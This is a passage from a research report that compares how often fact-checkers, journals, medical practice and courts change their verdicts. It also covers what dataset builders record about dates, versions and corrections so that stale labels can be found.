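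The 2.5 percent can include articles whose ratings did not change, so it is not a re-rating rate. Bigot (2020), in *PolitiFact*, an assessment for the International Fact-Checking Network, reproduces the site's corrections policy. PolitiFact tags an article when it finds a serious error that leads to a new rating or otherwise changes the article's general outlook, when it finds a factual error that does not affect the rating, or when it made no error but later adds something, such as a reply from the speaker. It does not tag articles for spelling mistakes.

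When the network asked for evidence that it corrects its work, PolitiFact gave two examples. It had written that more than 2,100 Michigan prisoners had died of COVID-19, when that was the number who had caught it. In a check of Elizabeth Warren on seafood imports, it had used government data that mixed the weights of live and processed fish. The first error was serious, but neither correction note mentions a new rating.

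The scorecard doesn't separate the three kinds, because it counts articles by their current rating. The 265 under False could include claims first rated Half True, claims always rated False, and claims whose fact-checks gained a quotation the day after publication. Some changed verdicts are probably missing from the 705, because a fact-check whose rating PolitiFact withdrew, like the one on Yan, has no current rating to count.

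The European results allow a guess at PolitiFact's rate. Excluding the 64 spelling and style corrections, which PolitiFact would not tag, 56 of the remaining 235 European corrections (24 percent) changed the verdict or method. The same share of PolitiFact's 705 tagged articles would be about 170, or 6 for every 1,000 articles it has published. That is three times the European estimate, but PolitiFact might be more willing than most to tag its articles. Its former editor Angie Drobnic Holan told iMediaEthics that the Clinton re-rating was "very unusual", though she was referring to the strange circumstances, not to re-ratings in general.

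A researcher could replace this guess with a count by opening the 705 articles, following the links to the archived versions and comparing the ratings. The count would miss unannounced changes, but it would give a re-rating rate for the organisation whose verdicts LIAR uses.

### Notes that lose their place on X

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, keeps a much better record. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post if enough people with different views find it helpful. X recalculates the result as new ratings arrive, and publishes all the notes and ratings and the history of each note's status. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) used the release of 1 October 2026, which has 3,133,544 notes and more than 235 million ratings.

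Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied a smaller set of 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X had displayed 43,782 of them, about one in ten. Of those, 13,202 (30.2 percent) later lost their helpful status and disappeared from the post.

This is more than 150 times the European estimate. Part of the gap must come from record-keeping, since X logs every change automatically and a newsroom decides for itself what to announce. But the two rates also measure different events, as the rating algorithm makes clear. It predicts the rating that a person u will give to a note n with this formula:

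predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from how raters have agreed with each other in the past. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is i_n, the helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared views can explain. X displays only notes that pass a certain threshold of helpfulness (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*).

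The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n as on the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03), so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. If everyone on one side calls a note helpful and everyone on the other side calls it unhelpful, the product f_u · f_n can account for that pattern almost by itself, and i_n stays low. Another thousand approving votes from the first side would do little to raise the score. A note needs approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and it can lose its helpful status if one side starts rating it unhelpful, even while most raters still like it.

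Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before a note was displayed with the four hours after. Display immediately increased the number of ratings by 17 percent for notes that stayed up and by 90 percent for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new votes were favourable, and the balance of votes improved more for the notes that disappeared. But raters whose voting history was opposed to the note writer's became more negative, especially toward the notes that disappeared. These raters cast only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the eight hours.

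The researchers then ran the algorithm again without the ratings that opponents gave after the notes were displayed, and the scores of notes that had disappeared rose more than those of the others. They conclude that notes disappear mostly because of polarised voting and less because of poor quality. Notes about politics and health were more likely to disappear than others, and notes about science and the economy were less likely to, which fits this explanation.

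Removing the most critical voters would raise the score of almost any note, so the rerun is weaker evidence than it may seem. It shows that their votes mattered, but some of those votes may have been justified. Chuai and colleagues did not check whether the 13,202 notes were accurate. They relied on earlier findings that the algorithm usually selects good notes, and on the observation that opponents marked down notes citing high-quality websites. They also say they cannot distinguish honest disagreement from coordinated manipulation.

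When X stops displaying a note, this report counts the change as a withdrawal, although the note can later be displayed again. The withdrawal doesn't show that the note is false. Its text still calls the post misleading, and X issues no finding that the post is accurate. This kind of withdrawal is much easier to trigger than one at PolitiFact, where editors have to decide to act.

X never displays notes that call a post "not misleading", so displayed notes can supply only the label "misleading". If a dataset builder labels posts with a displayed note as misleading and all others as accurate, a post whose note disappears will switch from misleading to accurate in a later version of the dataset because of a shift in votes. The "accurate" label would be unreliable even without such switches. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to verify. Only 3.3 percent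 had a displayed note, but Grok rated as false nearly half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that collected the same data, described displayed notes as tending to stay displayed. That is fair, since seven in ten do, but a dataset builder who used displayed notes as labels would have to expect the other three in ten to lose that status.

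### When two fact-checkers disagree

Fact-checkers can also disagree with each other without either changing its verdict, as PolitiFact and Logically Facts did over Andrew Cuomo. Lee and colleagues measured how often Snopes and PolitiFact disagree. They compared 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022, and found a matching PolitiFact claim for 749 of the Snopes claims. The two organisations gave different ratings in 228 of these cases, or 30.4 percent.

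By coincidence this is almost the same percentage as for the disappearing notes, but most of the differences are much less dramatic. Lee and colleagues went through all 228 by hand and assigned each one a cause:

| Cause of the different ratings | Claims | Share of the 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has finer rating categories | 98 | 43 percent |
| The two checks focused on different aspects | 59 | 26 percent |
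| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 | 25 percent |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, PolitiFact found it false | 13 | 6 percent |
| Contradictory conclusions | 1 | 0.4 percent |

The largest group of differences comes from the rating scales. Besides its five grades from True to False, Snopes has categories such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire, for which PolitiFact has no equivalent. Snopes may rate a genuine photograph with an invented caption Miscaptioned while PolitiFact rates it False, even though they agree about the photograph. Merging neighbouring grades doesn't solve this. When Lee and colleagues combined True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, the number of differences fell only from 228 to 193. Anyone comparing the verdicts still has to decide where Miscaptioned belongs on a scale of truth, and that decision creates or removes dozens of conflicts.

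The matching program mistakenly matched the 57 claims that differed in a key detail. It compared the words of two claims, giving more weight to rare words, and counted them as a match if they were similar enough. For example, it paired two consistent ratings: Snopes rated "Five people died during the Jan. 6, 2021, U.S. Capitol riot" True, and PolitiFact rated a claim that only one person died that day False.

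Without those 57 pairs, 171 of the remaining 692, or 25 percent, have different ratings. But Lee and colleagues inspected only the pairs with different ratings, and the other 521 must include false matches too. In a test on claims that people had already matched by hand, about a quarter of the program's matches were wrong. If the same is true here, only about 560 of the 749 pairs are genuine, and 171 of 560 brings the rate back to 30 percent.

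The differences in focus are harder to dismiss. Snopes rated as False a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay raise in 2022, while PolitiFact rated nearly the same claim Mostly False. Both reported that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because the budgets of lawmakers' offices had increased. Lee and colleagues do not count such cases as conflicts, which is reasonable for judging whether fact-checkers contradict each other on the facts. But a dataset needs one label per claim, so its builder would have to choose between the two ratings.

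The one contradiction that Lee and colleagues accept is also about interpretation. Ben Carson, later a candidate for president, wrote in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it Mostly False. Sian Lee, the lead researcher, told Penn State that having only one such case suggests "consistent and reliable fact-checking practices". However, counting the 59 differences in focus as contradictions too would raise the number from 1 to 60, or 8 percent of the matched claims.

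The high agreement is also partly due to the choice of claims. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong, and only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles in the study had a rating of True or Mostly True. Two organisations that rate most claims False will often agree by chance. An earlier study by Lim, which Lee and colleagues cite, found that PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s fact-checker agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less often in the ambiguous middle of the scale. Agreement can be lower still when fact-checkers do not choose the claims. Wack and Warren report an experiment by Renault and colleagues in which three hired professionals rated the same 188 posts from X and agreed with one another only 59.3 percent of the time.

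The 13 claims that Snopes rated Unproven and PolitiFact rated False are the most relevant to stale labels. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False and cited the Snopes article. Snopes apparently did not change its rating, since the claim was still Unproven in the data that Lee and colleagues collected, which run to August 2022. Unproven may have been the right verdict on 9 April, but a dataset that took its label from Snopes would have been outdated within days, and rechecking the Snopes page would not have revealed this.

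Thirteen disagreements out of 749 is 17 per 1,000, about nine times the European estimate for published verdict changes. The number is small, and Lee and colleagues describe only the DMX case in detail, so some of the others may reflect a stricter standard of proof at Snopes. Still, a dataset builder would probably find more outdated labels by comparing two fact-checkers than by waiting for either to publish a correction.

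## How often papers are retracted and medical or legal rulings overturned

Journals keep a better record of their changed verdicts than fact-checkers do. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally publishes a notice and leaves the paper online with a warning on it. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers scientific error and misconduct, has collected these notices in a database since 2015. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for papers, took over the database in 2023 and opened it to everyone. Medicine has no similar register of abandoned treatments, and the best-known official list of overturned rulings covers only the US Supreme Court. Published rates in the three fields range from well below 1 percent to more than 50 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided it by.

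### Retractions per year and per paper

Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. Much of the peak came from the academic publisher Wiley, which retracted more than 11,000 papers between late 2022 and early 2024 from Hindawi, a smaller publisher it had bought. Bradford explains in *Rising Retraction Rates* that thousands of the Hindawi papers came from paper mills, businesses that write fake manuscripts and sell the authorship.

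The number of retractions has fallen since. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, the yearly summary of an open database of retracted literature, counts 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5 percent fewer than in 2024. That count is probably too low. Retraction Watch told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that its own total for 2025 would likely rise, because its staff were still entering notices by hand. Its database had more than 55,000 retractions in February 2025 (*Weekend reads*, 2025) and more than 63,000 in January 2026 (*Weekend reads*, 2026). Some of those roughly 8,000 new entries must be older retractions added late, so 7,000 to 8,000 a year seems a fair guess for the current rate.

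In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, to check 107 million journal and conference papers published from 1992 to 2021. About 31,000 of them, or 0.03 percent, had a retraction flag in October 2025. The share was much higher among recent papers, reaching 0.12 percent for those published in 2021.

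They then modelled how the risk depends on the year of publication. Each of the N papers published in year t has a small probability i(t) of ending in retraction, so the expected number of retractions is N times i(t). The researchers compared three possibilities: i(t) stays constant, it grows by the same amount each year, or it grows by the same percentage each year. The last one fitted far better than the others:

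i(t) = i₀ · e^(g(t − t₀))

Here i₀ is the share in a starting year t₀ and g is the growth rate. The share doubles every ln 2 / g years. The estimated doubling time was 5.6 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 6.0), or growth of about 13 percent a year.

The curve could mean that science is getting worse or that more people are looking for bad papers, and Venturini and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Bradford that looking for bad papers is like cancer screening, where a disease seems rare until doctors test for it. Venturini and colleagues also warn that a temporary surge among papers from 2019 to 2021 may have distorted the doubling time, so it would be risky to extend the curve to papers published today.

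### How long retractions take

The median time from publication to retraction was about 21 years for papers from 1992 and about two years for papers from the last decade of the study. Venturini and colleagues attribute the drop to faster detection. That surely explains some of it, but part of the drop occurs because the data can include only short delays for recent papers. A 2015 paper that a journal will retract in 2036, for example, isn't counted yet. The 0.12 percent for 2021 will also rise, since those papers had been out for less than five years when the researchers checked them.

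*Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median delay of 18 months before retraction, but 18 percent of the papers took more than five years. Delays also depend on the reason for the retraction. Journals took a median of 18 months when the problem was misconduct and 13 months when it was a data error. An author who made an honest mistake has little reason to fight the retraction, whereas a misconduct case may need a long investigation.

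A dataset builder who waits two weeks before copying a verdict will avoid most corrections to fact-checks but almost no retractions of papers. To catch retractions, the builder would have to check the papers again about once a year for many years.

### Differences between publishers and fields

Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions from the Retraction Watch database, covering 1997 to early 2026. He picked the nine publishers with the most entries and added the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes much of computer science.

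| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Median delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.8 | 651 |
| PLOS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.5 | 758 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.5 | 818 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 |

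A dataset of 10,000 Hindawi papers would contain about 320 retracted ones, and a dataset of 10,000 Elsevier papers about four. The figure for IOS Press is probably much too high. Its denominator includes only 4,032 journal articles from three decades (the rest are book chapters), while RetractBASE lists 1,293 retracted articles from a single IOS journal.

A low retraction rate does not prove that a publisher's papers are reliable. In Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* (2026), Oppenlaender says the rates reflect "different editorial cultures and detection strategies, not just different levels of misconduct". ACM is the clearest example. Its digital library opened in 1997, but its first retraction in the database dates from 2020. Of its retractions, 98 percent cite compromised peer review and none cite plagiarism. Nearly all of the peer-review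 retractions come from two sets of conference proceedings that ACM retracted together in 2021. ACM describes its threshold for proving misconduct as "extremely high". In 2023 it said it would retract two papers by a pioneer of deepfakes for misconduct, but in May 2026 neither had been retracted, pending an appeal.

ACM's closest counterpart, the engineering society IEEE, has retracted almost 30 times as many papers, with a median delay of 41 days. But 9,526 of its retraction notices give little or no explanation.

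Retraction rates also differ by field. Venturini and colleagues put the 2021 rate in computer science at around 4.5 times the average, which would be about 0.5 percent. They advise caution, because computer scientists publish mostly at conferences and bibliographic databases cover conferences unevenly. If a database lists the retracted conference papers but misses many of the sound ones, the rate comes out too high. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* found a much lower rate of 0.043 percent, or 292 retractions among 679,874 papers from 2014 to 2024. That figure is also uncertain, because its publication counts for three shorter periods add up to about 778,000.

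These rates leave out bad papers that nobody has reported or that a journal has declined to retract. Oransky and the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne told Bradford that journals should probably retract more papers than they do, and that publishers don't always respond to reports of problems.

### Why a retracted paper is not a false one

Many datasets of scientific claims label a claim as supported because a published paper supports it. If the journal later retracts the paper, the claim loses that support but may still be true. The unreliable content that leads to a retraction can result from honest error, naive mistakes or misconduct, according to the 2019 guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), to which most large publishers belong.

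A plagiarised paper's findings may be sound if the authors copied them from a sound paper. If authors arranged for a friend to review their manuscript under a false name, nobody has properly checked the work, but the experiment may still have come out as they described. A conclusion drawn from invented data can also be true, if the author guessed well.

The publisher MDPI sorted the retractions of 2025 by their most serious problem in *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026). Compromised peer review and paper mills accounted for 43 percent, manipulated citations for 23 percent, and manipulated images or data for only 15 percent. Padding a reference list with irrelevant papers is a good reason to distrust an author, but it has little to do with whether the paper's findings are correct.

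In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) classified 16,663 retraction notices for papers published since 2013. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, sorted each notice into fraud, not fraud or unclear, and a third model settled the 297 cases where they disagreed. Fraud meant fabricated or falsified data, manipulated images or a finding of misconduct. Honest error, plagiarism, authorship disputes and publisher mistakes counted as not fraud. The models identified 1,540 papers, or 9 percent, as retracted for fraud.

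Bradford, by contrast, reports that misconduct accounted for 60 percent of retractions in health and basic life science as of April 2026. Bradford's category is broader than Markowitz's, because it includes plagiarism and other ethical violations. Markowitz's results also depend on how the notices are worded. MDPI's analysis points out that publishers often write vaguely to avoid being sued, and a model can't find fraud in a notice that doesn't mention it. Markowitz also had notices for only 16,663 of the 43,261 retracted papers collected for the study. The two models agreed almost perfectly with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.945), but this is weaker evidence than agreement with a human expert would be, because two models can share the same misreading.

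A minority of retractions are for honest error, the kind most likely to mean that the finding itself was wrong. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributed 21.5 percent of 181 retractions to error and 63 percent to misconduct; the other 15.5 percent had no stated reason. Oppenlaender found that 39 percent of retractions worldwide cited problems with results or conclusions, but the database allows several reasons per paper. More than half of these were among Hindawi's mass retractions, 92 percent of which cited this reason. Retraction notices rarely give a dataset builder enough information to tell which of the affected claims are false.

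### Papers that come back

Journals occasionally reverse a retraction. Oppenlaender found 98 reinstatements, against 46,087 retractions. Elsevier issued 86 of them, restoring about 1.3 percent of its retracted papers, and Taylor & Francis issued ten. Seven of the ten publishers have no reinstatements in this database. This may mean that their retractions are very reliable, or equally that they rarely reconsider them.

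In 2011, Springer Nature retracted two articles that Max Planck, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1918, had published in *Die Naturwissenschaften* in 1940 and 1942. The stated reason was "copyright violation", and nobody had questioned the content. The retractions were in the Retraction Watch database for a decade before Yves Gingras, a historian in Montreal, noticed Planck's name on a list of Nobel laureates with retracted papers. Gingras and a colleague wrote a paper about the case, journalists covered it, and on 6 July 2026 Springer Nature restored both articles, blaming "human error" (Retraction Watch, 2026). Gingras suspects that an automated copyright check flagged the articles.

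For fifteen years, any dataset that used the retraction flag to identify unreliable science would have mislabeled two sound papers. The database still lists both, now as reinstatements, so a program that only checks whether a paper appears there will continue to mislabel them.

### Reversed medical practices

Medical verdicts are rarely withdrawn by formal notice. Doctors adopt a treatment, often based on small or indirect studies, and years later a larger trial finds that it works no better than the older treatment or than doing less. Researchers call this a medical reversal. In 2001, a Belgian trial found that fewer intensive-care patients died when staff kept their blood sugar within a strict range, and many hospitals adopted the practice. In 2009, an international trial of about 6,000 patients found that strict control increased deaths. The answer key to a 2005 medical exam question on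 this subject could easily be wrong today, although no journal retracted the first trial.

Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, looked for reversals of established medical practice in all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 tested a medical practice, including 363 that tested one already in use. Of those 363 articles, 146 (40 percent) contradicted the established practice, 138 (38 percent) supported it and 79 were inconclusive.

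The 40 percent figure is the share of established practices that failed among those that researchers thought worth testing and whose results the journal thought worth publishing. It doesn't show that 40 percent of medicine is wrong, as people sometimes claim, because the 363 practices are not a random sample of what doctors do. Researchers seldom spend millions testing a treatment that nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg. A leading journal may also prefer a result that overturns common practice to one that confirms it.

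Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) extended the search in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*. They reviewed 3,017 randomised trials published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, the years after those covered by the first study. They found 396 reversals, or 13 percent of the trials. Cardiovascular disease was the most common area, with 20 percent of the reversals. A third of all the reversals concerned drugs.

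Herrera-Perez and colleagues divided the number of reversals by all the trials, including those of new treatments, which cannot reverse existing practice because nobody was using the treatments yet. Dividing the earlier study's 146 reversals by all 1,344 articles that tested a practice gives 11 percent, close to the later figure, so the drop from 40 to 13 percent does not mean that medicine improved. Neither study shows what share of current treatments would fail a good test, because no one has a list of all current treatments.

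Someone who maintains a medical benchmark could still search it for the practices on these lists, since older textbooks and guidelines are likely to be wrong about them. The lists contain hundreds of practices, but they come from searches of three journals, so finding no match would be only mildly reassuring.

### How quickly reviews go out of date

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a fixed method and usually combines their results into one estimate. Its conclusion, such as "the drug reduces the risk of stroke", is convenient to use as a label. But the conclusion rests on the studies available when the reviewers searched, and new trials keep appearing.

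*How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) examined 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published from 1995 to 2005, looking for later evidence that would justify an update. A review counted as out of date if new data changed the statistical significance of a main result or changed the size of the effect by at least half. It also counted if newer sources described the treatment's effectiveness very differently, or reported harms or caveats that would matter to a doctor's decision.

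By this standard, 57 percent of the reviews went out of date, and the median time until the first sign of this was 5.5 years. For 23 percent, it took less than two years. For 7 percent, the new evidence already existed when the review came out, because reviews take so long to write and publish. If the risk were the same every year, a median of 5.5 years would mean about one review in eight went out of date each year.

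A review can need an update without being wrong. If the estimate of how much a drug cuts the risk of stroke falls from 25 percent to 10 percent, a yes-or-no label for whether the drug reduces that risk stays the same. In *Investing in updating*, French and colleagues (2005) compared the 1998 reviews in the Cochrane Database, the best-known collection of systematic reviews, with the versions there four years later. Reviewers had updated 254 of 362 reviews, and 23 of those updates (9 percent) changed the conclusion, which is closer to a changed label.

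That may be an underestimate for the whole collection. The other 108 reviews kept their conclusions only because nobody had updated them. Some of them may have been the most outdated of all, and a dataset builder who went back to the source would have found the old conclusion still in place. The study is also more than twenty years old, so the pace may be different now that researchers publish many more trials.

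### Overruled, reversed and narrowed rulings

A court's ruling can lose its force in several ways. On appeal, a higher court can reverse the ruling, which changes who wins the case. A court can also overrule it in a later, different case by announcing that it is no longer binding precedent, which usually doesn't affect the parties to the old case. A court can also narrow a precedent by limiting it to certain situations, or distinguish it by finding that the facts of the new case are different enough that the old rule does not apply.

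The *Constitution Annotated*, the Library of Congress's legal commentary on the US Constitution, includes an official list of decisions overruled by the US Supreme Court. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) used it to build a dataset of 236 entries up to 2025 for *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* The list includes a decision only if a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling that decision. Some entries contain more than one overruled case. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), for example, the Court overruled two recent decisions that had kept evidence about a murder's effect on the victim's family out of sentencing hearings.

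David Schultz, a political scientist, counted 25,544 Supreme Court opinions and judgments after oral argument from 1789 to 2020. By that count, the Court has overruled about 1 percent of its decisions. The true share is slightly higher because some entries in the list of overruled decisions cover several cases, and it also depends on which of the Court's many short orders count as decisions.

The Court has become more willing to overrule its decisions, or at least to say when it does. Zhang and colleagues divide the entries into three 72-year periods, with 17 entries between 1810 and 1881, 65 between 1882 and 1953, and 154 between 1954 and 2025, or about two a year in the latest period. There were also many more old decisions to overrule by then, so the risk to any single precedent has grown less than the number of overrulings.

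The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *House v. Mayo* after 53 years, but one of the two decisions it overruled in *Payne* was only two years old. A precedent's age is therefore not a reliable guide to which labels in a legal benchmark will remain correct.

The official list does not record when a ruling is narrowed, although narrowing can change the answer to a legal question as much as overruling can. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court set rules on abortion that depended on the trimester of pregnancy. In 1992 it kept the basic right but dropped the trimester rules, and in 2022 it overruled *Roe*. A label based on *Roe* for a question about what a state could regulate in the second trimester was therefore out of date thirty years before the case was overruled.

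Milder treatment of this kind seems to be far more common than outright rejection. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, compiled 239 examples of one case citing another, with labels from a law librarian's study of commercial services that track precedents. The later court had limited, distinguished or declined to follow the earlier case in 156 examples, criticised or questioned it in 49, and treated it as overruled, reversed or otherwise invalid in 30. All the examples came from citations that at least one service had flagged as negative, so they don't show how often courts treat precedents negatively overall. In ten examples the flag was a mistake. The categories are also not clearly separated, since 46 of the 239 examples have more than one acceptable label, even though Demir and Canbaz had left out those on which reasonable experts might disagree.

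Rates of reversal on appeal are much higher than rates of overruling because they are calculated only from decisions that were appealed. Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, studied 8,038 civil trials in 46 large US counties and the 549 appeals from them that reached a conclusion. Appeals courts reversed 33.7 percent of the jury verdicts and 27.5 percent of the judges' decisions they reviewed. They reversed 41.5 percent of the time when the defendant appealed and 21.5 percent when the plaintiff did.

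A third of the appealed verdicts were reversed, but those reversals made up only about 2 percent of all 8,038 trials. The higher figure alone is therefore a weak reason for a dataset builder to give up on trial rulings as labels. Only 7 percent of the trials led to a concluded appeal, and those were not typical. Appeals are expensive, so people tend to bring them when a lot of money is at stake and their lawyers see a possible mistake. The US Supreme Court's reversal rate also comes from a selected group of cases, to an even greater degree. The court chooses which appeals to hear, reviews only a tiny fraction of decisions, and reverses about two-thirds of those it reviews.

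The 2 percent is not an error rate either. Many losing parties settle or can't afford to appeal, and appeals courts mostly check whether the trial judge applied the law correctly. They usually accept the trial court's findings of fact, so they can uphold a ruling even if the jury believed the wrong witness.

### Which rates can be compared

The table gives each rate with the group it refers to. Where a source reports only counts, the percentage is a simple division.

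| What happened | Rate | Out of | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal retracted the paper | 0.12 percent | all papers published in 2021 | to October 2025 | Venturini and colleagues |
| Journal retracted the paper | 0.043 percent | 679,874 urology papers | 2014–2024 | *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* |
| Publisher restored a retracted paper | 1.3 percent | Elsevier's retracted papers | 1997–2026 | Oppenlaender |
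| New study contradicted an established practice | 40 percent | 363 articles testing one, in one journal | 2001–2010 | Prasad and colleagues |
| Trial contradicted an established practice | 13 percent | 3,017 trials of any treatment, in three journals | 2003–2017 | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
| Review needed an update | 57 percent | 100 systematic reviews | published 1995–2005 | Shojania and colleagues |
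| Update changed the review's conclusion | 9 percent | 254 updated Cochrane reviews | 1998–2002 | French and colleagues |
| Supreme Court overruled its own decision | about 1 percent | about 25,500 decisions | since 1789 | Zhang and colleagues; Schultz |
| Appeals court reversed the trial court | 28 to 34 percent | 549 concluded appeals | trials in 2001 | Eisenberg and Heise |
| Appeals court reversed the trial court | about 2 percent | 8,038 civil trials | trials in 2001 | Eisenberg and Heise |

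Few of these figures can be compared directly. Oppenlaender's publisher rates are comparable with one another, except the one for IOS Press, because they come from the same database and the same years. The two studies of medical reversals are comparable once both use all tested practices as the denominator. The two studies of reviews are not, since one counted new evidence and the other counted new conclusions. The 40 percent for medical practices covers only practices that someone chose to test, while the 0.12 percent for papers covers every paper, including the great majority that nobody has tried to check. The two figures therefore don't show that journals are hundreds of times more reliable than doctors.

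A dataset builder needs to know what share of all verdicts of a given kind are changed within a known time. The rates of 0.12 percent for papers and 2 percent for civil trials are of this type, and the 1 percent for Supreme Court decisions roughly fits. The rate for papers is close to the estimate of fewer than 2 changed verdicts per 1,000 European fact-checks, but the two will diverge as a dataset ages, because journals are still retracting papers from the 1990s.

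## What dataset builders record about dates, versions and corrections

To find stale labels in a dataset, someone has to know when the institution reached each verdict, where it published the verdict and when the dataset's builder copied it. A link to the published verdict lets them check it again, and the date of copying limits the search to later changes. Once a builder starts correcting labels, users also need a change log. Otherwise two researchers who download the dataset in different years may unknowingly score their models against different answers.

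### Dates and links in fact-checking datasets

LIAR has none of this information, but some later datasets have most of it. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) contains 118,112 English-language claims from 39 fact-checking organisations. Each row has the article's publication date and URL, the original verdict and a simplified verdict. The rows have no retrieval date, but the researchers report that they scraped the websites between 16 January and 8 February 2025. That is enough for a single scrape, but if somebody adds newer claims, as the researchers suggest, each row will need its own retrieval date.

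Altuncu and colleagues took two cleaning steps that could remove the traces of a changed verdict. First, they deleted claims nearly identical to another claim from the same organisation. A program could easily treat PolitiFact's two articles on Hillary Clinton's marked e-mails as duplicates, and Altuncu and colleagues do not explain which copy they kept. Second, they deleted rows without a verdict, so a claim whose rating PolitiFact had withdrawn could drop out of the dataset.

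When different organisations checked the same claim, however, the researchers kept all the verdicts. A user of FACTors can compare PolitiFact's rating with Snopes's, but often can't compare PolitiFact's first rating with its second.

Outdated labels are probably a minor problem in FACTors compared with errors made in simplifying the verdicts. Altuncu and colleagues reduced the verdicts to six categories. They converted the short, common ones by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, and trained a language model to classify the other 45,800 or so. The model was right 84.9 percent of the time in a test, so perhaps 7,000 of its labels were wrong before the researchers reviewed the 1,564 it was least certain about. At the European rate of fewer than 2 published verdict changes per 1,000 fact-checks, fewer than 240 of the 118,112 verdicts would have changed. Each row includes the verdict's original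 wording, so a user can redo the conversion.

*Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) introduces Politi-Fact-Only, a smaller dataset of 2,982 PolitiFact claims built to test models without hints from the fact-checkers. Its nine fields include the date of the claim, the date of the fact-check and a link, but no retrieval date. The researchers took the labels from a dataset published in 2022 and scraped the articles later. If PolitiFact re-rated a claim in between, the row would combine the old label with the text of the new article. The researchers also deleted by hand every sentence that revealed the verdict. That would include an editor's note about a re-rating, so a user who did not follow the link would have no warning of the mismatch.

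Dates can be wrong too. The sample record in Shukla and colleagues' paper lists 19 November 2018 as the claim date and 7 December 2018 as the fact-check date, but its article text describes a photograph taken in February 2021. The dates probably belong to a different claim.

How a builder groups ratings determines which re-ratings change a label. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) scraped 35,014 statements from PolitiFact and Snopes with their verdicts and fact-checking dates, then sorted the verdicts into true and false, counting Half True as false. Under that rule, re-rating Marco Rubio's claim from Mostly True to Half True changes its label from true to false, while Clinton's claim stays labeled false despite a larger re-rating, from Half True to False.

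Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, did more than the others to keep a dataset current. They add 1,000 claims for each quarter and have promised to continue until at least the end of 2028. The first 25 quarterly sets cover January 2020 to March 2026. They collect each fact-check's web address and publication date, and look in the page's code for a modification date, which is a useful sign that something may have changed. They also download each rating again from the fact-checker's own website, so they should catch re-ratings made before the download.

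The new sets are meant to test models on claims that were not in their training data. Rothermel and colleagues consider only the newest quarter generally suitable for reliable benchmarking, but fact-checkers have had the least time to correct its verdicts. None of the seven steps in the quarterly procedure revisits verdicts in older sets. This limitation is more pronounced in CimpleKG, the collection behind CIMPLE Explorer. It gains new fact-checks daily, yet the Explorer's entry on Ashley Biden's diary kept a verdict that Snopes had replaced.

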